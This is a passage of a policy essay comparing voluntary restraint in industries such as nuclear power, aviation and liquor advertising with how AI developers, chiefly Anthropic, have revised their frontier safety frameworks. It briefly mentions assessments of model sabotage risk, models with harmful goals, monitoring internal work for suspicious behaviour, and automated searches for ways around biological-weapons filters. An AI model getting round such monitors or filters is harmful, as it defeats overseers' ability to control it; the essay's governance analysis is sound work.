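By 1981 some former advocates of caution wanted to loosen the guidelines further than the NIH did. David Baltimore, one of the organizers of Asilomar, proposed with Allan Campbell that the guidelines become a voluntary code with no penalties. The advisory committee debated this for months, then voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory. If commercial or scientific interests had controlled the process, they would probably have got the voluntary code.

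The feared hazards had still not appeared when Fredrickson looked back in 1991. This suggests that the risk was low, though he warns against using such hindsight to judge what scientists decided in 1975, and the same caution applies to the 1978 decision to relax the rules. Even so, learning best explains most of the relaxation, because the largest exemptions covered the bacteria that scientists understood best. Commercial and political pressure probably affected how quickly the NIH relaxed the rules and how much doubt it was willing to accept.

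### Telling justified relaxation from erosion

Outsiders can judge a decision to relax a limit partly by whether the evidence came first and covered that particular limit. The early NIH rules called for strict containment at the start and for relaxation only after a substantiated change in the assessed risk. The treatment of K-12, a weak laboratory strain, mostly followed this principle. Good results with K-12 would not have justified exempting experiments with dangerous viruses. Seagram's argument about beer did not justify its advertisements by this standard, because it showed that the ban was unfair to distillers but not that advertising whisky on television was harmless.

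Restraint also depends on who has the burden of proof. The revised guidelines of December 1978 suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. When the burden moves from researchers to critics in this way, an experiment whose risks nobody has tested loses its precautions, even though nobody has learned anything new about it. The shift can be reasonable after years of reassuring results, but a company that makes it without them meets the definition of erosion.

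The difference is easier to see when people agree in advance on a procedure for changing the rules. The 1976 guidelines had no such procedure, and Walters thinks this made even sensible proposals look like violations. From 1978 the NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public. The NIH also added 14 members to the committee, including six who were not biologists. This reduced but did not remove the conflict of interest in having scientists judge the risks of their own experiments.

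A body that follows the evidence should be able to tighten its limits as well as loosen them. The NIH tightened its limits when new uses raised new dangers. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without authorization, and the NIH restricted his funding. A few years later its committee began to review proposals for human gene therapy one by one, even though most of the old laboratory rules were gone.

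### How the five cases compare

| Case | How long the limits lasted | What triggered the change | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquor advertising | 60 years on radio, 48 on television | Seagram's advertisements in 1996 | Competition from beer and wine, with little threat of legislation |
| Production Code | 34 years of enforcement | Loss of control over cinemas, then television and foreign films | Competition after enforcement weakened; a fading threat of censorship |
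| Comics Code | 56 years, with looser rules over time | The departure of Marvel, DC and Archie | A fading regulatory threat and publishers that succeeded without the seal |
| Facebook's privacy | Less than 15 years, if it was a commitment | The disappearance of rivals | Entrenchment, though critics dispute the case |
| Recombinant DNA | Nearly four years from Asilomar to the first major relaxation | New evidence about the bacteria | Learning, with commercial and political pressure |

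Acceptance alone doesn't explain any of the five cases. It comes closest to explaining the comics case, but publishers who sold comics without the seal also helped to end that code. Facebook is the strongest example of entrenchment weakening restraint, but the company's power over its users mattered more than their approval. The distillers and film studios kept their limits for decades after the public had accepted their products, which suggests that acceptance may make a limit easier to drop but not give a company a reason to drop it.

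The three longest-lasting limits also depended on gatekeepers who could keep violators out of the market. The film studios controlled cinemas, the comics code issued a seal, and the television networks refused liquor advertisements. These limits weakened as companies found ways to reach customers without the gatekeepers' permission. Facebook's limits, by contrast, weakened as users lost their alternatives and the company no longer needed to compete for them.

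Only the DNA rules were meant to prevent physical danger, so the other four cases are a weak guide to safety restraint. The harm from a film or comic depends heavily on what people find offensive or unsuitable, so a limit can lose its purpose when those attitudes change. Public attitudes don't change how infectious a germ is. Companies can also test the public's tolerance for an advertisement and withdraw it if people object, as NBC did within months, but a toxic gas leak can't be undone and can turn the public against a whole industry, as Bhopal did for chemical makers. Firms in a dangerous industry therefore have a reason for restraint that distillers and comic-book publishers never had, and they still have it after the public accepts their industry.

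## Which industries grew more careful as they matured?

American electricity companies ran commercial reactors for more than 20 years before setting up a private body to police themselves. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

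A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough and that the nuclear industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". The recommendation is quoted in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979, and every company licensed to run a commercial reactor has belonged to it ever since.

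Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, drew on more than 100 interviews and found that safety practices before the accident were appalling and that INPO became a powerful force for change afterward. The title refers to the utilities' belief that a disaster at the worst-run plant could close all the others. The industry had been careless from the start, so it had little early restraint to lose. Its history shows that an established industry can become more careful, but it is not evidence that industries keep their early promises.

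### How INPO puts pressure on a utility

INPO starts by inspecting the plant. Its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes teams of 15 to 20 people, some borrowed from other utilities, who visited each plant about every two years. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and radiation protection. The utility had to commit to correcting the weaknesses they found, and the next team checked whether it had corrected them.

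Since the 1980s INPO has also graded each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). The team gives the score privately to the utility's chief executive. Chief executives must also attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said there that he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units. The system makes safety a personal concern of the executive who controls the budget.

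INPO has no legal authority over its members. If a utility ignores it, INPO's chief executive can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. As of 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but suspension would have made it harder for the utility to get insurance. The utilities' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, bases members' premiums partly on INPO's evaluations. Federal regulations require reactor owners to have financial protection against accidents, so utilities can't easily stay out of INPO even though membership is legally voluntary.

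The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors and can fine their owners, backs up INPO. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's peer pressure worked much better once the NRC had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management had to change, and its top executives left.

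### What improved

In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns (scrams) a year. By 2007, INPO reports, the median output was above 91% and most plants had no automatic scrams in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. In its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO says performance was still near record levels at the end of 2024, although scrams had increased for a time after two record-low years.

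These are INPO's own figures, and they cannot show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Economists studying the chemical industry's safety code could compare members with non-members, but every American nuclear utility joined INPO. NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit. But Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to INPO's work.

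The absence of another meltdown since Three Mile Island is weaker evidence of increased care than it seems. About 100 American reactors have run for 45 years since the accident, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years, compared with perhaps 450 reactor-years before it. If the danger had stayed the same throughout, the chance that the only meltdown fell in the early period would still be about one in eleven. The fall in scrams and radiation doses is better evidence because it rests on many more events.

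There have also been near misses. Lyman (2009), a critic of the industry, considers the 2002 incident at Davis-Besse the most severe of its time. The NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown for leak inspections, and workers later found that acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture and made recommendations that it says every American plant carried out. But INPO was already more than 20 years old, and its inspections had not prevented the damage.

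### Care that pays for itself

Much of what INPO asks of utilities also saves them money. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million, so a plant that went from six scrams a year to none would save about $60 million annually. A utility would want most of those improvements even if it didn't care about its reputation.

Filters for radioactive gas are a harder test of the nuclear industry's caution, because they earn nothing unless a reactor has a severe accident. Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation* reports that European regulators began to require them after Three Mile Island, but the American industry thought them too expensive and American regulators did not require them. Japan did not require them either. When three reactors at Fukushima released unfiltered gas in 2011, the contamination displaced about 100,000 people long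 term. NRC staff later estimated that filtered vents would cost $15–20 million per reactor, about as much as two emergency shutdowns (scrams).

The American nuclear industry became much more careful about everyday operation but declined a fairly cheap precaution against catastrophe. Voluntary care grew where it also kept the plants running, which seriously limits the nuclear case as evidence against erosion.

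### Secrecy and a close regulator

INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential because it thinks staff will speak frankly only if outsiders cannot use their words against the company. Members must not use the reports for commercial advantage and are expected to keep them out of lawsuits. But confidentiality also prevents the public from checking whether the scores are honest or how a badly rated plant responded.

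The regulator has sometimes withheld safety information from the public too. GAO found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC held back a public warning about a safety problem because INPO had already told the industry privately. That was a small share of the roughly 90 such notices the NRC issued each year, but GAO recommended publishing them even when INPO had already told the industry. It found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, though in 1982 the NRC had cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

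Other critics thought the NRC was too weak. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". INPO, by contrast, accused NRC staff in the 1990s of interfering in plant management, and the NRC's chairman ordered an investigation, according to Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review*. INPO's accusation suggests that the NRC had not fully given in to the industry, but the chairman's response shows that the industry had influence.

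### Has nuclear restraint begun to loosen?

Some critics argue that the improvement after 1979 did not last. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* blames a Republican Congress for weakening safety culture in the 1990s. Riverkeeper (2011), an environmental group, says the legal safeguards eroded. After the accident, Congress and the NRC raised the industry's self-insurance requirement from $560 million to an eventual $9.3 billion and required funds for dismantling old plants. Riverkeeper argues that complacency later let a few large companies move their reactors into limited-liability subsidiaries, which can protect a parent company from some of the cost of an accident.

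The National Nuclear Accrediting Board, an independent body that judges plants' training programmes, now renews their accreditation every six years instead of every four. INPO's own inspections have also become lighter at good plants. Teams of about 18 to 25 people still carry out international peer reviews, but between those reviews a strong plant may get a visit from a core team of only four. INPO made the change in 2021 because performance had improved. It now also monitors plant data continuously and gives weaker plants more attention. Its total staff, including people on loan, grew slightly, from about 360 in 2007 to 375. Since the lighter oversight depends on each plant's results, this looks more like learning than erosion, although outsiders have to trust scores they cannot see.

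New companies may be a bigger problem. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. One start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to a system designed for large reactors, and another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Many of these firms have no operating plant yet, so they have little to inspect. They also never experienced the benefits that persuaded the utilities. If they don't join, the industry as a whole could become less careful even if INPO's members stay as careful as they are now.

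The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was planning fewer inspections, partly on the grounds that the nuclear industry's safety culture is strong. That culture developed under a regulator with the power to close plants, so reducing oversight could remove one of the things that made it strong.

### Airlines and their near misses

Commercial airlines also learned the importance of sharing safety information. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land. Six weeks earlier, pilots from another airline had nearly hit the same mountain for the same reason, but only their own airline had been warned.

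In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, opened a confidential reporting system. The space agency NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. Pilots choose whether to report, but the law has long required airlines to use certified aircraft and crews.

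Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that airline passengers worldwide had a one in 350,000 chance of being killed each time they boarded a flight between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 the chance was one in 13.7 million, nearly 40 times lower. Better engines, cockpit warning systems, training and regulation all contributed, so confidential reporting explains only part of the improvement.

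Aviation could still become less careful after decades of falling accident rates. The FAA let Boeing employees do too much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### Insurers who inspected steam boilers

Steam boilers powered nineteenth-century factories and ships, and often exploded. In April 1865 an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,000 people. The following year, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured. It could refuse to cover a dangerous boiler, and it had a financial reason to inspect them carefully because it paid for the damage when they exploded.

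Insurance can make owners less careful, because an owner who no longer bears the full cost of an explosion has less reason to prevent one. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts, such as inspections, safety conditions and higher prices for risky customers, outweigh this effect. Boiler insurers could reduce harm this way because an inspector could see corrosion or a faulty valve before the boiler failed. But careful owners may also have been more likely to buy insurance, which would make the inspections look more effective than they were.

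Much of this voluntary system eventually became mandatory. After a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state adopted rules for boiler construction. Engineers published a national code in the following decade, and other states gradually made it law.

| Industry | What firms or workers chose to do | What the law required |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Join INPO, accept its evaluations and lend it staff | A licence, NRC inspections and financial protection against accidents |
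| Airlines | Report their own mistakes and near misses | Certified aircraft and crews |
| Steam boilers | Buy insurance and accept the insurer's inspections | Federal inspection of passenger steamboats; little for most factory boilers until states adopted rules |

### What made restraint harden, and whether AI has it

Visible accidents prompted the change in all three industries. Nobody could dispute that a reactor had melted or a boiler had exploded, and investigators could usually work out why. Frontier AI only partly meets this condition. Developers have had public incidents, but none has threatened the whole industry as Three Mile Island did, and some harms would be hard to trace. If a chatbot's advice helped someone plan an attack, investigators might never find out.

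The firms also need to share the losses. Nuclear utilities shared a reputation and an insurer, and in 1979 most of them had local monopolies, so they could help one another without losing customers. AI developers share a reputation to some extent, but they compete for the same customers, and one company's accident could send business to another. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission that investigated the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill saw INPO as a possible model for oil companies but thought it would be difficult to transfer. Nuclear power had only 26 owners and 66 sites. AI developers have the same advantage of being few. Schrope's *Government and Industry Get So-So Grades on Oil Spill Prevention Efforts* reports that two years after the spill, former members of the commission gave the oil industry a C+ for its response, so even a terrible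 accident was evidently not enough to produce another INPO quickly.

Firms also need an inspector with the power to punish them. Andrew King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, puts penalties first among the features of effective self-regulation, followed by impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. INPO has all three. Frontier AI mostly lacks penalties. Outside testers examine some models and safety systems, but usually with the developer's permission, and they cannot take away its licence or insurance. Trout proposes a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers, that would cover catastrophes at a few large companies. He doubts that one will appear unless governments require developers to buy the insurance.

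A credible regulator makes firms more likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants that had committed to policing themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation worked worst where the public most needed it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

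An AI developer that makes a safety promise only to escape punishment may do the minimum, while one that expects regular inspections has a reason to keep its promise afterwards. Some governments have begun to establish this kind of oversight by adopting binding rules for frontier AI, but no American agency licenses frontier models or keeps inspectors at developers' offices as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants.

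## How have AI developers rewritten their safety commitments?

In February 2019, OpenAI set one of the first well-known safety limits on a language model. It announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Over nine months it released four versions of increasing size, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) to the full 1.5 billion. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two graduate students had built and released a similar model. Both facts help explain why OpenAI ended the limit, but entrenchment doesn't, because hardly anyone depended on GPT-2.

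In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks, to protect their models from theft and to make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also agreed to develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images, publish each model's abilities and limits, study harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the companies intended to keep them until laws covered much the same issues. None of the eight required a company to withhold a model that did badly in its tests.

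Sixteen companies, including the same four, went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 that would define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, so the strength of its promise depended on the framework it wrote.

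### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft once a model could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promised to pause training and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. The policy left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, so the promise was vaguest about the most dangerous models.

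Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | What Anthropic loosened or removed | What it added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; fixed safety margins in tests | A threshold for models that speed up AI research; internal reports on abilities and safeguards |
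| 2.1, March 2025 | The promise to define each level's tests one level ahead | A threshold for models that help state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The pause commitment; stronger security as a company promise | Public Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Nothing substantial | A clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
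| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | Power for an oversight trust to request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A narrower definition of help with novel weapons | A lower bar for how much damage such weapons could do |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Access to full Risk Reports for all cleared staff; at least 200 must still see them | A duty to disclose that it has cut material from a public report |

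Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares the exception's wording in the first two versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency". Its example was "a clearly bad actor" who was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and whom AI could help to stop. Version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, even if that developer was not a bad actor and no catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said that it would then also press the American government to regulate.

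This wider exception was in a footnote, while the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Readers could easily have thought the promise firmer than it was.

Some of the smaller changes came just as a rule became inconvenient. In its public log of updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it missed several requirements of the first version of its safety policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area did not design its tests to establish the required safety margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then relaxed both the deadline and the margin. The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic may be right that a three-month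 deadline produced rushed tests, but it relaxed the rules without having learned that its models were safer than it had thought.

The May 2025 change is harder to judge. In the same month that Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into use, it decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting unrestricted access, which was more likely to happen through tricking the model than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the model. This reasoning about which threats matter is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had presented it well before it had to meet the standard.

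### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It instead lists the company's own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

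The two lists differ most for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep central records of all its critical development work, use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour, and examine its models for dangerous tendencies. It recommends that the industry go much further and that developers be able to make a strong case that even the best-equipped governments could not steal such a model and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. This would require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organization. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously presented this level of security as its own commitment.

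Anthropic also removed a threshold that it was close to reaching. Version 2.2 required the company to write an "affirmative case" if a model could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, explaining how it had reduced the danger from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that could fit two years of AI progress into one year.

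Of all the changes, this one looks most like a company moving a limit because it was about to reach it. Anthropic dropped its duty to show that the risk was acceptable, but it still did much of the analysis. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and had just published such a report for Opus 4.6.

The new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, continue that analysis. In them, Anthropic has to assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. The reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they pose significantly more risk than its public ones. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals. By its own assessment, Anthropic met at least one of them early. It reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that in October 2026, almost three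 months before the target date, it finished building an automated system that matches outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its biological-weapons filters.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its safety policy when it announced version 3.0. It had found its thresholds too ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and stronger models become available before such trials end. Anthropic does not argue that AI has become less dangerous, so learning that the risk is lower cannot explain the change.

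The second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate", in which the federal government put competitiveness and growth first. The third was that some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND calls its highest security level "currently not possible" and says reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic gave up its promise because it feared pausing alone. It argues that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. But it concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose.

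In Lyon and Maxwell's model, companies restrain themselves to prevent a law and relax when the law becomes unlikely. Anthropic, by contrast, says it hoped its thresholds would help persuade governments to impose binding rules on all developers, and it changed course when they did not. Either motive would lead a company to relax at about the same time, so we cannot infer the motive from the timing.

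Critics charged Anthropic with breaking a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Williams and Freund report that some people think the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests, while others complain that the company made a conditional promise look binding. Anthropic therefore either broke a firm promise or failed to correct a flattering misunderstanding of a conditional one. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which makes no exception for what competitors do.

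Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it. They worry that it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. But they had never thought a pause likely. In their view, keeping the old promise would have forced Anthropic in a crisis either to pause and fall behind or to use the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own model added little to the danger. The old thresholds also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. Williams and Freund prefer an openly weaker policy to a strong one that the company would not follow, though they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

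Defenders of the rewrite also stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. Claude's filters against helping with biological weapons, for example, were the same after the rewrite as before. Anthropic withdrew a promise about models it had not yet built, which weakened its written commitments without changing its current practice. This defence has merit, but the promise to pause was mainly meant for those future models.

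Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If only one rival adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily wait. Williams and Freund point out that the company used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind.

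### A threshold that no longer requires a pause

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still in force in mid-November, defines the threshold for automated AI research more precisely. AI would reach it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it doubled the pace of progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold advance, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold advance (9 × 9) in one year.

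Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. If progress without AI would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, and AI keeps it at ninefold, then AI has doubled the pace, because two years at threefold make ninefold. But the threshold would not be met, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, and that a steady trend might just continue.

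METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI, soon checked how Anthropic had applied this definition by examining a confidential version of the company's August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

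Zinner reports that Anthropic told prospective investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold by itself. For a model that accelerated AI research this much, version 2.2 would have required security against theft by governments, and a pause if that security was not ready, unless Anthropic used its exception. Version 3.4 requires the company to pursue its own security and monitoring plans and report on them. Anthropic had once promised to stop in this sort of situation, though the comparison is inexact because the old rule depended on what a particular model could do.

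At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay will last six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it if dissatisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Version 3.1 had made clear that Anthropic remained free to take such a step. But Anthropic can also choose not to wait, and delaying a release is a narrower step than stopping training.

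Anthropic's chief executive has not returned to the old position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first, but he wants to slow development down. He proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He also reports that Anthropic, without waiting for its rivals, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access similar to an employee's. The essay partly answers Williams and Freund, who complained in the spring that Anthropic blamed a lack of regulation but campaigned too little for it.

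### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act independently. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower.

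In April 2025 OpenAI simplified the scale to high and critical, stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, and made self-improving AI a separate category. It still planned to halt development of a critical model until it had worked out adequate safeguards. But it added a competitor clause, which allowed it to reduce its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the reduction publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. On paper this exception was narrower than Anthropic's of October 2024, which applied as soon as a rival was on track to pass a threshold.

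Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, was less firm. The company said that if a model approached a dangerous level of ability before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment or take other measures, such as more precise tests. In the second version, from February 2025, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic used much the same reasoning a year later. Google DeepMind also expanded its framework in September 2025, adding the risk that models could manipulate people on a large scale and extending its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities.

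Meta published its framework in February 2025, in time for the Seoul deadline. The company promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk if it could not reduce that risk. But a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe such as a major biological attack. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta's would not be unique. The definition could work like a competitor clause, but unlike OpenAI's, it did not require a public announcement.

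The table follows Anthropic's policy to July 2026 and the other three frameworks through their 2025 versions.

| Company | Pause commitment | Competitor clause | Outside review | Coverage of internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Firm in 2023, apart from emergencies; since 2026 only if it has a clear lead or rivals are careful | Widened in 2024; replaced in 2026 by promises to match careful rivals | Added in 2026, but compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models or at the trust's request | Added to Risk Reports in 2026 for models that pose significantly more risk than public ones |
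| OpenAI | Kept for critical models, subject to the competitor clause | Added in 2025 | Audits planned in 2023; in 2025, outside tests where OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | Since 2025 includes significant AI agents used only inside the company |
| Google DeepMind | A pause or other measures in 2024; weaker since 2025 | Added in February 2025 | Not compulsory | Added in September 2025 for advanced research models |
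| Meta | A halt for critical risks that it cannot reduce | None by name, but similar in effect | Not compulsory | Limits on which staff may use high-risk models |

Developers have thus tended to weaken their promises to stop while adding promises to examine and disclose. The American distillers made a similar exchange when they dropped their broadcasting ban but published complaints and added rules for websites. Developers usually give up less by disclosing than by stopping. Disclosure is still useful, since outsiders learned from METR's review that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold months before the company announced it.

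The three competitor clauses all date from the six months between October 2024 and April 2025. California's governor had vetoed an AI safety bill just before then, and in January 2025 a new president revoked the main federal order on AI. That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. The dates therefore fit both a fading threat of regulation and growing competition. Entrenchment fits the evidence less well. OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic and should have been harder to replace, yet Anthropic widened its exception first and later made the most explicit retreat.

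Anthropic had also promised the most, so it had the most to retreat from. Google and Meta published their frameworks later and promised less. This is what one would expect if restraint weakens as AI becomes accepted, but the difference could equally be due to Anthropic's founders, who started the company because they were worried about AI.

### Military use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all loosened their limits on military work in 2024. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. In June, Anthropic made an exception to let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. In November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, although its standard terms still prohibited military use.

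Google made the starkest reversal. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, it promised not to build AI for weapons or surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted that list of forbidden uses on 4 February 2025, the day it published the second version of its safety framework. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition. By the summer of 2025, the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

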